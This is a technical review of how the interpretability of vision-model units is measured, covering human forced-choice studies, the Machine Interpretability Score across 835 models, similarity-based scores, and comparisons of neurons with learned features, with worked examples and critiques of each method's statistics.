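Of 133,310 responses, 76,000 passed the checks. The other 43% were rejected, 10,570 of them only because the same person had taken part before. None of the checks depended on how people did on the real trials, so the filter didn't directly select for high scores. But the results describe attentive people, who were probably more patient than the average user of an image model.

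### Scores near 80% for every model

With photographs as reference images, all nine models scored around 80%. Most of the differences between them were not statistically significant. No model was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest of the nine, and the two newest architectures, ViT and ConvNeXt, scored slightly below it.

Greater accuracy did not help either. The models ranged from about 60% to 85% on ImageNet, but with photographs, accuracy and interpretability were unrelated. Zimmermann and colleagues had expected scale to help partly because of work by Geirhos and colleagues on human-like errors. That reasoning assumes that models that behave more like people have units that are easier to understand, but the comparison found no such link among the nine models when it measured human-likeness with Geirhos and colleagues' benchmark.

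Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every model tested with them. Zimmermann and colleagues left out the two transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make synthetic images for them. With synthetic images, interpretability did fall as accuracy rose. More accurate models may be harder to understand, but the method could also be the cause, since it was developed and tuned mostly on GoogLeNet. To reduce this bias, the researchers set the most important parameters separately for each unit, but they say they could not revisit every design choice. The robust ResNet-50 did better with synthetic images than every other model except GoogLeNet, as earlier work had suggested, but photographs were still far more helpful.

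The study's abstract describes the newer models as "sacrificing interpretability for accuracy", which is a stronger claim than the data support. With photographs, the better of the two types of explanation, the gaps between models were far below the 10 points that the researchers had set as the threshold for practical relevance. ResNet-50 and ViT-B, for instance, scored 83% and 80%, according to Colin and colleagues. The study does show that a large gain in accuracy came without any visible gain in interpretability, which is evidence against the claim that capability tends to make models much easier to understand.

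### What an average can hide

In most models, a layer's position was a poor predictor of how well people understood its units, but in both CLIP models the later layers were clearly more interpretable than the early ones. This correlation was strong and highly significant in the CLIP models, and much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet alone. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to understand at the expense of early ones.

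If that is right, whether more data helps depends on the layer. A model's average can stay the same while its late layers improve and its early layers get worse. Engineers who reuse a foundation model mostly work with its last layers, so those layers matter more to them than the average.

An average over units can hide a similar change. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) searched separately trained vision models, including DINOv2, for pairs of neurons that respond to the same inputs, which they call Rosetta neurons. The models had between 80 million and 5 billion weights. The number of Rosetta neurons grew with the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would therefore have only three to five times as many Rosetta neurons, and their share would fall to between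 a third and a half of its previous value.

As models grew, the Rosetta neurons also became more selective, each responding to a narrower and more coherent set of inputs, while the other neurons remained less selective. A bigger model would then contain more clear neurons than a small one, but a random sample of 84 units would include fewer of them. People might not find these neurons easier to understand, since a neuron can respond very selectively to a pattern that nobody recognizes.

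### How far the nine-model result reaches

Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test every model. They left out the largest vision model of the time because its developers had not released the weights. They thought it unlikely that testing more models would change the results much, but the range of sizes was narrow by current standards. ConvNeXt-B is 13 times as large as GoogLeNet, while the largest DINOv3 model is about 75 times as large as ConvNeXt-B.

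The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training data. The CLIP models saw 400 times as many images as their ImageNet counterparts, but they also learned from captions instead of class labels. If more data helped interpretability and the change of objective hurt it, the two effects could have cancelled out.

The study is also limited by its assumption that features line up with individual neurons. If a network spreads its features over many neurons, a test of single neurons will miss them. The researchers argue that single neurons must carry some meaning because people did much better than chance, but they accept that this doesn't rule out other ways of storing information. They also grant that a better explanation method might show that models are more interpretable than they seem. The units that were easy with photographs only partly matched those that were easy with synthetic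 images, so a third method could well produce another ranking.

Cost also limits such experiments. Crowd workers were paid about $12,000 in total, and testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units the same way would have cost around $25,000 for that one small network. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore released their data as ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI), which contains all the responses, with confidence ratings and reaction times, for 767 units. They hoped that others would use it to build a program that predicts how well people will understand a unit. There was plenty of variation to predict, since units within a single model differed far more than the models did. Their own first attempts used simple measures, such as how localized a unit's activation is, and found no reliable relationship between these and how well people understood the unit.

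### When the images are less extreme

The query images in the main experiment came from the extremes of each unit's ranking. To test whether people understood more than these extremes, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with less extreme query images and the same reference images. The strong query image came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations in the medium version, the 95th in the hard version, and the 85th in the hardest.

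Performance dropped sharply at the first step, falling close to chance with synthetic reference images. The researchers left these images out of the harder versions because people had already scored fairly low with them in the easy version. With photographs, performance kept falling as the query images became less extreme. The units that people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best later, so a high score on the easy test is a poor guide to how well people understand a unit's ordinary behaviour.

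The step from the easy version to the medium one is larger than the researchers suggest when they call the medium version only slightly more difficult. They drew their images from ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs. In the easy version, the strong query images were among the top 200 or so for their unit. In the medium version, they were at the 99th percentile, so about 13,000 photographs activate the unit more strongly. Someone who has seen only nine of the strongest images has to guess how the unit responds to images far down the ranking.

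The harder versions would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at the top of its range and something else further down. Zimmermann and colleagues checked this by plotting the activations of 15 random units from GoogLeNet. Each plot had a single peak and tapered off smoothly towards the strong end, so they concluded that the query images probably reflected the same kind of behaviour as the reference images. This is reassuring but not decisive, partly because GoogLeNet wasn't one of the two models in the harder experiment. Also, if a unit responds very strongly to cats and a little less strongly to car bonnets, the two groups of activations can overlap and produce one smooth slope.

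In that case, though, the participants' failure would be informative, because it would show that nine photographs of cats were an accurate but incomplete explanation of the unit, one that left out the car bonnets. Most of the images that a deployed model processes are not among the top 200 for any given unit, so an explanation that works only at the extreme covers little of what the unit does. The harder versions covered only two models, so it is unknown whether the other seven would still have scored about the same as each other away from the extremes.

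### Beyond top activations

Researchers also judge units by their top images outside the forced-choice test. Many programs now write short descriptions of neurons, such as "dogs" or "striped fabric", and researchers commonly check these by showing people the images that activate the neuron most and asking whether the description fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that this check measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that contain the described thing. It doesn't count the images that contain the thing but don't activate the neuron.

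A hypothetical set of 10,000 photographs includes 4,000 of animals, 50 of which show Dalmatians. A neuron is active only on the 50 Dalmatians. The descriptions "animal" and "Dalmatian" both fit all of its top images, so both have 100% recall. But someone who used "animal" to predict when the neuron is active would be wrong about the other 3,950 animal photographs.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, instead measured the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described thing over the whole collection D:

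$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the image contains the thing and 0 if it doesn't. The μ's and σ's are the averages and standard deviations of $a$ and $c$. In the example, if the neuron's activation is either on or off, "Dalmatian" gets a correlation of 1 and "animal" gets about 0.09.

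For this measure, people would have to label all 50,000 images in the collection for each description, which would cost about $600 per description. To save money, Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP to predict which images match each description. They then showed people mostly images that were likely to affect the result, and gave those images less weight in the calculation to correct for choosing them more often. This cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

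They also had to deal with mistakes, because workers gave the wrong label about 23% of the time. When the thing is rare, errors like these swamp the true answers. If 5% of images contain it and one worker says yes, the probability that the worker is right is only

$$\frac{0.77 \times 0.05}{0.77 \times 0.05 + 0.23 \times 0.95} \approx 15\%.$$

If three workers independently say yes, the probability rises to about 66%. Using these probabilities instead of a majority vote cut the number of workers needed per image to about a third. Overall, the method was about 40 times cheaper, and the team could test 1,000 neuron-description pairs for $2,160.

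Oikarinen and colleagues tested five methods for describing neurons on 100 neurons each from ResNet-50 and a supervised vision transformer. Even the best method, Linear Explanations, reached an average correlation of only about 0.2. It was the only one designed to fit a neuron's whole range of activations. Methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers think this is partly because those methods use only the images that activate a neuron most, and so produce descriptions too specific to cover weaker activations.

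A correlation of 0.2 can't be compared directly with a forced-choice score of 80%. In this study, a program wrote each neuron's description and workers only marked which images contained a given thing, so they never tried to understand a neuron. A yes-or-no label also can't match activations that vary by degree, so even a very good description would usually correlate at less than 1. The low scores could come from poor descriptions or from neurons that no short description fits, and the researchers call for better explanation methods, more interpretable models or both.

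## Replacing the participants with a computed score: 835 models compared

The forced-choice test that Zimmermann and colleagues gave to people mostly requires judging which pictures look alike, so a program that measures image similarity might be able to take the test in place of a person.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues made an early attempt to replace participants with a program in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023). The program compared each query image with the nine strongly activating reference images and chose the query with the closest single match. It measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in an older network, here AlexNet. The program's choices matched people's fairly well in the early layers of ResNet-50 but not in the later ones. Scores in the early layers reached up to 0.71,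 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Klindt and colleagues then used a simpler index, the average similarity among a unit's top five images, to compare neurons with directions they had found by clustering a layer's activations. The directions scored higher, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. But they also scored higher in untrained networks, so a higher score doesn't prove that the network learned the direction.

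### How the Machine Interpretability Score works

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), which estimates how often people would choose the right image for a unit. MIS uses DreamSim to measure how similar two images are. DreamSim turns each image into a vector using several vision models, then takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Its developers had fine-tuned those models on people's judgments of which images look alike.

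For a query image q, the program computes its average similarity to the nine strongly activating references, s(q, E⁺), and to the nine weakly activating ones, s(q, E⁻). It then takes the difference:

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-).$$

The strong query image q⁺ should have a larger difference than the weak one, q⁻. A sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns the gap between them into a probability of choosing correctly:

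$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big).$$

The MIS is the average of p over 20 tasks with different images. The researchers fitted only one number, α (reported as 0.16), using 5% of the units that people had judged, so that the scores would cover about the same range as people's.

The researchers probably divided the gap by 0.16, although their formula implies multiplying. If the similarities are plain cosines, they lie between −1 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 4, and multiplying would give a score of at most σ(0.16 × 4), or about 0.65. The paper reports scores as high as 0.99, and dividing gives scores in that range.

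This example uses the unit that responds to nets and fences, with a tennis racket and a sand dune as the query images. The similarities are invented.

| Query image | Similarity to strong references | Similarity to weak references | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis racket | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Sand dune | 0.28 | 0.36 | −0.08 |

The gap is 0.28, which gives a probability of σ(0.28/0.16) = σ(1.75), or about 0.85. In another task, the strong query image might be a fishing boat with a net in one corner. It looks more like the lakes among the weak references than like a fence, so the gap is −0.02 and the probability is 0.47. The average of these two probabilities is 0.66.

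### Checking the score against people

Zimmermann and colleagues compared the MIS with the human scores from the nine-model study and found a Pearson correlation of 0.98 after averaging over each model's units. This is less impressive than it looks. The comparison had 14 points because people had judged two of the models in several settings. All nine models had scored around 80% in the standard setting, so much of the spread probably came from settings where the task was harder. Two cruder similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS, also did just as well as DreamSim, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99.

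Predicting the scores of single units is harder. The correlation was 0.80 with DreamSim, 0.70 with DISTS and about 0.5 with LPIPS. Even a perfect predictor would not reach 1, because each unit's human score averages only about 30 answers. If the true rate of correct answers for a unit is 80%, a sample of 30 will typically be off by about 7 percentage points. The researchers simulated this noise and estimated that the highest achievable correlation was 0.82. Because DreamSim's 0.80 is already close to that limit, showing that a new score is better than the MIS would take more human answers.

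The researchers also tested whether the MIS could predict results for units that nobody had judged yet. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 such units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest. The highest-scoring units had an average MIS of 0.99 in both networks, and the lowest-scoring units averaged 0.63 and 0.59. On Mechanical Turk, 236 people took the forced-choice test. They did best on the units with the highest MIS and worst on those with the lowest, with the randomly chosen units from the earlier study in between. Across the new units, the correlation between MIS and human performance was 0.85. Extreme units are easier to tell apart than typical ones, which raises the correlation, and the test covered only convolutional networks. Still, this is good evidence that the MIS can predict how people will do on the forced-choice test.

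### More accurate models score lower

On average, computing the MIS for every unit in a model takes less than an hour on one graphics card. Zimmermann and colleagues computed it for more than 70 million units in 835 models. They estimate that testing that many units with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. Almost all the models came from timm, a public library of vision models, and had at least some training on ImageNet's labels. The comparison therefore leaves out models such as DINOv2 in the frozen form that engineers usually reuse.

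Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate models tended to score lower. The paper gives the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and MIS as −0.5 in its text and −0.54 in its figure, so accuracy accounts for 25% to 30% of the variation in scores among models.

The nine-model study found no relation between accuracy and interpretability when participants saw photographs, but this is compatible with the 835-model result. If the true correlation is −0.5, a random sample of nine models would show a statistically significant correlation only about a quarter of the time. The differences between models are also small. Scores across all 835 models span about 11 points, barely more than the 10-point gap that the earlier study treated as large enough to matter in practice.

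Some models are also much more accurate than GoogLeNet but score almost as high:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average MIS |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| A version of ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 Small (a vision transformer) | 85.7% | 0.890 |

EVA-02 Small's accuracy is over 16 points higher than GoogLeNet's, and its MIS is less than 2 points lower. The overall trend is evidence against the claim that capability tends to raise interpretability. But models like EVA-02 Small suggest that high accuracy doesn't require a large loss of interpretability, at least as measured by the MIS.

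### The worst units make most of the difference

The most interpretable units score about 0.95 in nearly every model, so most of the differences between models come from the lower-scoring units. In the models with the widest spread, the units form two groups. One group scores much like the units of other models, and the other scores just above 0.5, close to what a participant would get by guessing.

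Colin and colleagues link this tail of uninterpretable units to superposition. A simpler explanation for part of it may be how some models are built, regardless of their accuracy. The four models with the widest spread are three ResMLPs and a gMixer, unusual designs that use plain linear layers to mix information between image positions. Zimmermann and colleagues show one of the lowest-scoring units from each model, and three of the four units come from the mixing layers.

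Layer type also matters in more ordinary models, where units in linear and convolutional layers scored slightly higher than those in normalization layers. Among normalization layers, LayerNorm, which is common in newer designs, scored below the older BatchNorm. A newer model might therefore be more accurate and have a lower average score without one causing the other. The 835 models also aren't independent, since they include 18 versions of the standard ResNet-50 that differ mainly in their training.

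Scores also varied somewhat with a layer's position and width. The average score started high, fell over the first fifth of a network, rose through most of the rest, and dropped again in the last tenth. Wider layers scored higher than narrower ones in the same network. This fits the argument that greater width reduces superposition, although the researchers caution that width may be correlated with other factors, such as depth.

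The paper's headline correlations for convolutional and linear layers, 0.85 for depth and 0.94 for width, make these effects look stronger than they are. The researchers sorted the layers into 30 groups by depth and five by width, then correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation. Without grouping, the correlations were 0.38 for depth and 0.26 for width.

### Interpretability during training

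To follow a single model as it improved, Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) and computed the MIS after each epoch.

The untrained network already scored above chance, and its units seemed to depend heavily on colour. The average score jumped to about 0.93 during the first epoch, mostly because of gains in the later layers, then declined over the rest of training as accuracy rose. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as one for the colour blue, which makes a fish slightly more likely, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to understand. The top images of several units whose scores had dropped sharply fit that explanation.

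The score peaked while the network was still a poor classifier, which is not what we would expect from Chris Olah's conjecture. Olah was mainly comparing different models, though, and this is one network with one training recipe. A unit that detects blue is easy to understand, but a network made mostly of such units can't do much, so the early peak may be weak evidence about whether people can understand a capable model.

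### Where the score could go wrong

Because the 835 models differ so little on average, a small bias in the MIS could produce the whole trend. Suppose a unit responds to things people sit on, and its top images show a throne, a bicycle saddle and a tree stump. Participants might work this out, but DreamSim could rate the images as dissimilar because they look so different. If more accurate models have more units like this, they would get lower scores even if people understood their units just as well. The human data cover only nine models, too few to rule this out.

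DreamSim also relies on vision models that resemble some of those being studied, including models with CLIP-style training. It might therefore rate images as similar when people would not, especially the top images of related models. This would probably raise the scores of newer models, so it is unlikely to explain why more accurate models score lower.

The MIS also has the same weaknesses as the forced-choice test. In the example with the racket and the dune, the program can do better than chance using only the weak references. The dune's similarity to them is 0.11 higher than the racket's, and σ(0.11/0.16) is 0.67, so the program would score 67% without any information about what activates the unit. Like the human study, the 835-model comparison tested only the networks' own neurons and channels.

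The MIS can also score features from a sparse autoencoder. Zimmermann and colleagues saw no strong benefit from autoencoders on a GoogLeNet layer whose units already averaged 0.91. On a ResNet-50 layer, autoencoders with ten times as many features as the layer had units raised the average from 0.85 to as much as 0.92.

### Scores based on how alike the top images are

Later researchers dropped the forced choice and measured how similar a unit's activating images are to each other. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced the MonoSemanticity score (MS), an average of the similarity between every pair of images, weighted by how strongly both activate the unit:

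$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}.$$

Here $a_n$ is the unit's activation on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of images n and m according to DINOv2. (The paper's own formula divides by the number of pairs, but then a feature that responds to only a few images could never get near the reported scores, which go up to 1.)

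In a large CLIP model, the original neurons had an average MS of 0.01. Features from sparse autoencoders on the last layer averaged between 0.12 and 0.23, and the best scored far higher. This seems much bigger than the improvement in MIS, but the MS hardly distinguishes the original neurons from one another, since their scores had a standard deviation of less than 0.001. Most neurons probably have a middling activation on almost every image, so nearly all images count after rescaling, and the score is close to the similarity of two random images. Yet people got about 80% of forced-choice trials right on ordinary neurons, including those of CLIP models, so a score near zero doesn't mean that a neuron is meaningless to people.

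To check the MS against human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed 71 Mechanical Turk workers the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set looked more similar and more focused on one thing. They tested 1,000 pairs of units and took the majority of three answers for each pair. People chose the unit with the higher MS 79% of the time. Agreement was about 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and at least 93% when they differed by more than 0.8. The researchers deliberately included many pairs with large differences, but most features have fairly similar scores, so agreement on randomly chosen pairs would probably be lower.

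*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) used a similar measure called clarity. The researchers cropped each of a neuron's top images to the part that mattered most, then averaged the similarity between all pairs of crops. They also measured polysemanticity by splitting the images into two clusters and checking how much the clusters differed. In studies with more than 218 participants, their measures correlated with people's judgments at above 0.74.

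Dreyer and colleagues' results on capability partly contradict the 835-model comparison. A more extensively trained and more accurate ResNet-50 had clearer neurons than the ordinary version, and small, less accurate convolutional networks tended to score lower than larger ones. Vision transformers also scored lower than ResNets. One likely reason for the disagreement is that Dreyer and colleagues scored only the penultimate layer, where neurons often correspond to particular classes, while the MIS averages covered nearly the whole network.

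The score also depends on the kind of similarity it measures. The ordinary ResNet-50 had learned a mop-like pattern that it used to recognize both mops and Komondors, a breed of dog with a white, corded coat. The better-trained network had a separate concept for the breed. By default, SemanticLens measures interpretability with DINOv2, which may represent dogs and mops too differently to give the shared pattern a high clarity score. A person who saw the pictures side by side would probably notice the resemblance at once.

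Participants in both user studies compared sets of images they could already see. Neither study tested whether they could predict a unit's response to a new image, and people can agree that a set looks coherent while being wrong about what activates the unit. In one of the SemanticLens tasks, participants saw three sets of images, two of them from the same neuron, and had to find the odd one out. The computed measures often did better than the participants. Dreyer and colleagues take this as a sign that such measures can be more reliable than people, though they add that the participants may have been rushing. But if a measure detects a connection that people miss, it will overestimate how well they understand the unit.

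This would become a bigger problem if developers used such scores as a training target, which Zimmermann and colleagues hope will become possible. They warn that doing so could produce models that score very well but whose inner workings are still hard for people to understand.

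## Two flaws in the forced-choice comparisons

The nine-model study and the 835-model comparison both use a test in which one of two images is correct, and both apply it to a network's own neurons and channels. Colin and colleagues argue that these two choices make it impossible to compare models fairly.

### Answering by elimination

In a forced-choice trial, a participant can choose the right image by ruling out the wrong one. In an example from Colin and colleagues, the weakly activating reference images make it obvious that the unit isn't a corn detector. A participant can therefore reject the query image that looks like corn and answer correctly without knowing what the strongly activating images have in common.

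Borowski and colleagues suggested including weakly activating images in studies that aim for the best possible performance, and these images help partly for a legitimate reason. If the strong images show birds against the sky and the weak ones show empty skies, participants can see from the contrast that the bird matters. Elimination does not require this kind of understanding, because it works even when the strong images mean nothing to the participant.

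To measure how often elimination works, Colin and colleagues repeated the test on two of the nine models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000. These images reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit. If the test measured only how well people understand a unit, participants should now have scored 50%.

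They did better than that on both models. For ResNet-50, 62 participants got 60.0% of 2,480 trials right (95% interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For ViT-B/32, 46 participants got 53.6% of 1,840 trials right (95% interval 51.3% to 55.9%). The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because these intervals treat all trials as independent even though each person answered 40 of them. In Borowski and colleagues' experiments on GoogLeNet, people who saw no reference images scored close to 50%, so the query images alone are unlikely to reveal the answer. The extra points more likely come from the weakly activating images.

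Colin and colleagues don't explain why elimination works better on ResNet-50. Perhaps many of its units can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so the lowest-ranked images share a pattern of their own. If a unit is instead inactive on thousands of images, its lowest-ranked images will be a random assortment, and participants will have nothing to rule out.

### A reversal that depends on the arithmetic

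The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's baseline, the score that people got without informative images. They report a gain over baseline of 23 points for ResNet-50 and 27 points for ViT-B/32 (26.4 when calculated from the rounded figures), which puts ViT-B/32 ahead.

Subtracting the baseline is a poor correction because a model with a higher baseline has less room for improvement. If participants had scored 100% on both models, subtraction would still rank ViT-B/32 as more interpretable, because its score would be 46.4 points above its baseline, compared with 40 points for ResNet-50.

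A better option is to adapt the earlier formula for guessing. Suppose participants understand a fraction u of the units and fall back on elimination for the rest, where they are right with probability b. Their score s is then

$$s = u + (1-u)\,b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = \frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

Dividing each model's gain by the largest gain possible over its baseline gives 57.5% (23/40) for ResNet-50 and 56.9% (26.4/46.4) for ViT-B/32, nearly a tie.

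People might also combine both kinds of evidence in a single trial, as the Machine Interpretability Score does when it adds up similarities to the strong and weak references. If so, comparing odds makes more sense. With informative images, the odds of a correct answer rose from 1.5 to 4.9 on ResNet-50 and from about 1.2 to 4 on ViT-B/32.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
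| Score without informative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain, by subtraction | 23 points | 26.4 points |
| Gain as a share of the room left | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Factor by which the odds rose | 3.3 | 3.5 |

The order changes from one correction to the next, and even the largest of these leads could be noise. ResNet-50's original score has a margin of error of about 2 points. If ViT-B/32's is similar, the 3.4-point difference between their gains has a margin of about 4 points once the uncertainty in the baselines is included. The flaw is therefore large enough to undo a ranking based on 3 points, but there is no good evidence for the opposite ranking.

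### Replacing neurons with features

Even a test without shortcuts could mislead if it examined the wrong units. If some networks spread each feature over many neurons and others don't, a test of individual neurons will score the first kind too low, however easy their features are to understand.

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024; revised March 2026) compared neurons with learned features in three online experiments, with 481 participants and 16,835 responses. The experiments used two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and the older VGG16. There had been little direct human evidence on this question. In an earlier comparison on a language model, a single author had rated 162 neurons and features.

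To find the features, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization. A layer's activations form a table A, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. None of the entries is negative, because these networks apply a step called ReLU that sets negative values to zero. The method looks for two smaller tables, also without negative numbers, whose product is as close as possible to A:

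$$\min_{Z \ge 0,\; D \ge 0} \; \lVert A - ZD^{\top} \rVert_F.$$

Each column of D is a feature, represented as a direction in the space of neurons, and Z records how much of each feature every input contains. The double bars denote the total error, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors across all entries.

In a toy example, a layer has three neurons and processes photographs of a brick wall, some ivy and an ivy-covered brick wall, in that order:

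$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 & 3 \\ 4 & 5 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The table on the left is A, and the two rows on the far right are the features, brick and ivy. Since no value can be negative, features add together without cancelling, and the third photograph is brick plus ivy. The second neuron responds to both materials, so its top images would confuse a participant, while each feature stands for one material.

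Colin and colleagues preferred this method to a sparse autoencoder because it is more stable, and because an autoencoder can learn directions with negative entries, which activations after ReLU cannot have. But the method requires non-negative activations, which convolutional networks such as these two have, so the study provides no direct evidence about transformers.

The researchers paired each of 80 neurons per network with one feature. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, factorized the layer's activations on those images into ten features, and kept the feature that was strongest in the most images. They didn't pick the feature with the most influence on the network's predictions, because they hadn't chosen the neurons that way. A check showed that the features they kept affected predictions about as much as the neurons did in ResNet50, and slightly more in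 VGG16, so participants weren't just judging tidy patterns with little effect on the network's predictions.

The pairing favours the features in one respect. If a neuron responds to brick, ivy and rust, the method keeps only the most common of the three. Participants who see that feature have an easier task than those who see the neuron, but they learn about only part of what the neuron does. The researchers say that future work should test features learned from a whole layer's activations.

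### Three experiments with people

The task was again to choose between two query images, and each participant saw either neurons or features. The first experiment used the standard layout on ResNet50. In the second, the researchers tried to prevent elimination by showing the same kinds of objects on both sides of the screen. If both sides show monkeys, for example, knowing that the unit isn't a monkey detector doesn't help. The researchers looked up the ImageNet labels of the strongly activating reference images and searched the 400 images that activated the unit least for nine with the same labels. When they couldn't find enough, they moved up WordNet, a database that arranges words into categories, so that a search for one breed of dog could widen to dogs in general. After up to four rounds, they had matching sets for all but one unit, which they dropped.

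The third experiment applied the same control to VGG16. The analysis covers the 392 participants who passed the checks for attention and understanding.

| Experiment | Network | Semantic control | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with features than with neurons in every experiment, and the margins of error, about 1.5 points for each score, are too small to explain the gaps. In both networks, features from deeper layers were easier to understand, with correlations of 0.35 for ResNet50 and 0.38 for VGG16, while the correlations for neurons were weaker and not significant. Testing only neurons would therefore underestimate how much people can understand, especially in the last layers, which engineers mostly reuse.

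The semantic control lowered the score for ResNet50's neurons by 2.6 points, from 78.8% to 76.2%. The elimination experiment allows a rough estimate of what a complete fix would do. With a baseline of 60%, a score of 78.8% implies that people understood 47% of the neurons. If they could only guess on the rest, they would have scored 73.5%. The control produced about half of that drop, which fits the researchers' impression, from looking through the trials, that it was only partly successful. They give the example of a unit that responds to fish scales. Fish activate it most and other animals activate it least, so there may be no weakly activating fish to use for comparison. The score for features didn't fall under the control, so elimination is unlikely to explain their advantage.

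The first experiment also shows how much a score can shift between studies. It measured 78.8% for ResNet-50's neurons, 4.2 points less than the 83.0% Zimmermann and colleagues had found. Colin and colleagues regard this as a successful replication, but their set-up differed from the earlier one. They recruited people on Prolific instead of Mechanical Turk, moved some units to a neighbouring layer, and drew the strong reference images from the top 150 of 50,000. The earlier study's reference images were far more extreme, coming from roughly the top 200 of 1.3 million. Still, the gap between these two measurements of one network is larger than the 3 points that separated ResNet-50 from ViT-B in the nine-model study.

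### ResNet50 against VGG16

ResNet50 and VGG16 scored about the same when people judged neurons (76.2% and 77.1%), but ResNet50 scored higher when people judged features (85.1% to 81.5%).

Colin and colleagues attribute this to superposition. They measured how closely each feature d lines up with a single neuron, using a formula from Patrik Hoyer's work on sparsity. For a layer with p neurons,

$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert d \rVert_1 / \lVert d \rVert_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1},$$

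where $\lVert d \rVert_1$ is the sum of the entries' sizes and $\lVert d \rVert_2$ is the vector's length. The result is 1 if the feature uses one neuron and 0 if it uses all of them equally. In the toy example, brick scores 0.53 and ivy, which uses two neurons equally, scores 0.43. ResNet50's features averaged 0.40 and VGG16's 0.45, so ResNet50 spreads its features more widely and a test of its neurons undersells it.

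The measurement doesn't prove that superposition is the cause, because a network can spread its features across neurons even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Rotating a layer's activations, for example, would spread the features over more neurons without adding any features.

ResNet50 is also more accurate than VGG16, scoring 76% on ImageNet against 72%. So in this pair, the more capable network has the more understandable features. If the difference is real, the pair is a counterexample to the claim that more capable models must be less interpretable.

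The difference is open to some doubt. The reported p-value of 0.016, which matches a one-sided test, accounts for variation between participants but not between features, and only 80 features represent everything each network has learned. If features vary as much as neurons did in the pilot for the nine-model study, a comparison of two samples of this size has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, which is larger than the 3.6-point gap.

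Colin and colleagues also say that their result contradicts the Machine Interpretability Score, which ranked VGG16 (89.3%) above ResNet50 (87.4%). But the conflict is smaller than it sounds, because those scores were for neurons, and on neurons the participants also put VGG16 slightly ahead.

### Independent evidence from AlexNet

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about neurons with a different method and task. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, they compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

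For each neuron or component, Dey and colleagues made a strip of images that ran from one end of its range to the other. They showed 22 participants two versions of the strip, one in the right order and one shuffled, and asked which changed coherently from left to right. A guess is also right half the time in this test, but there are no weakly activating references to help people rule out an answer. On average, people did better with components than with neurons in every layer, and the gap was widest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

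The components also gave a more complete picture of the network than individual neurons did. In the first fully connected layer, 42 components captured 80% of the variation in activations, while 2,782 neurons were needed to capture the same share. In most layers, removing the leading components also hurt AlexNet's accuracy more than removing the neurons that varied most. The human evidence is limited, though, because it comes from 22 people and a single old network. Recognizing a smooth progression is also easier than predicting how a unit will respond to a new photograph.

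A layer has no more principal components than neurons, so the components can't give every pattern its own direction if the layer represents more patterns than it has neurons. The components still did better than neurons, which suggests that neurons are hard to interpret partly because patterns are spread across them.

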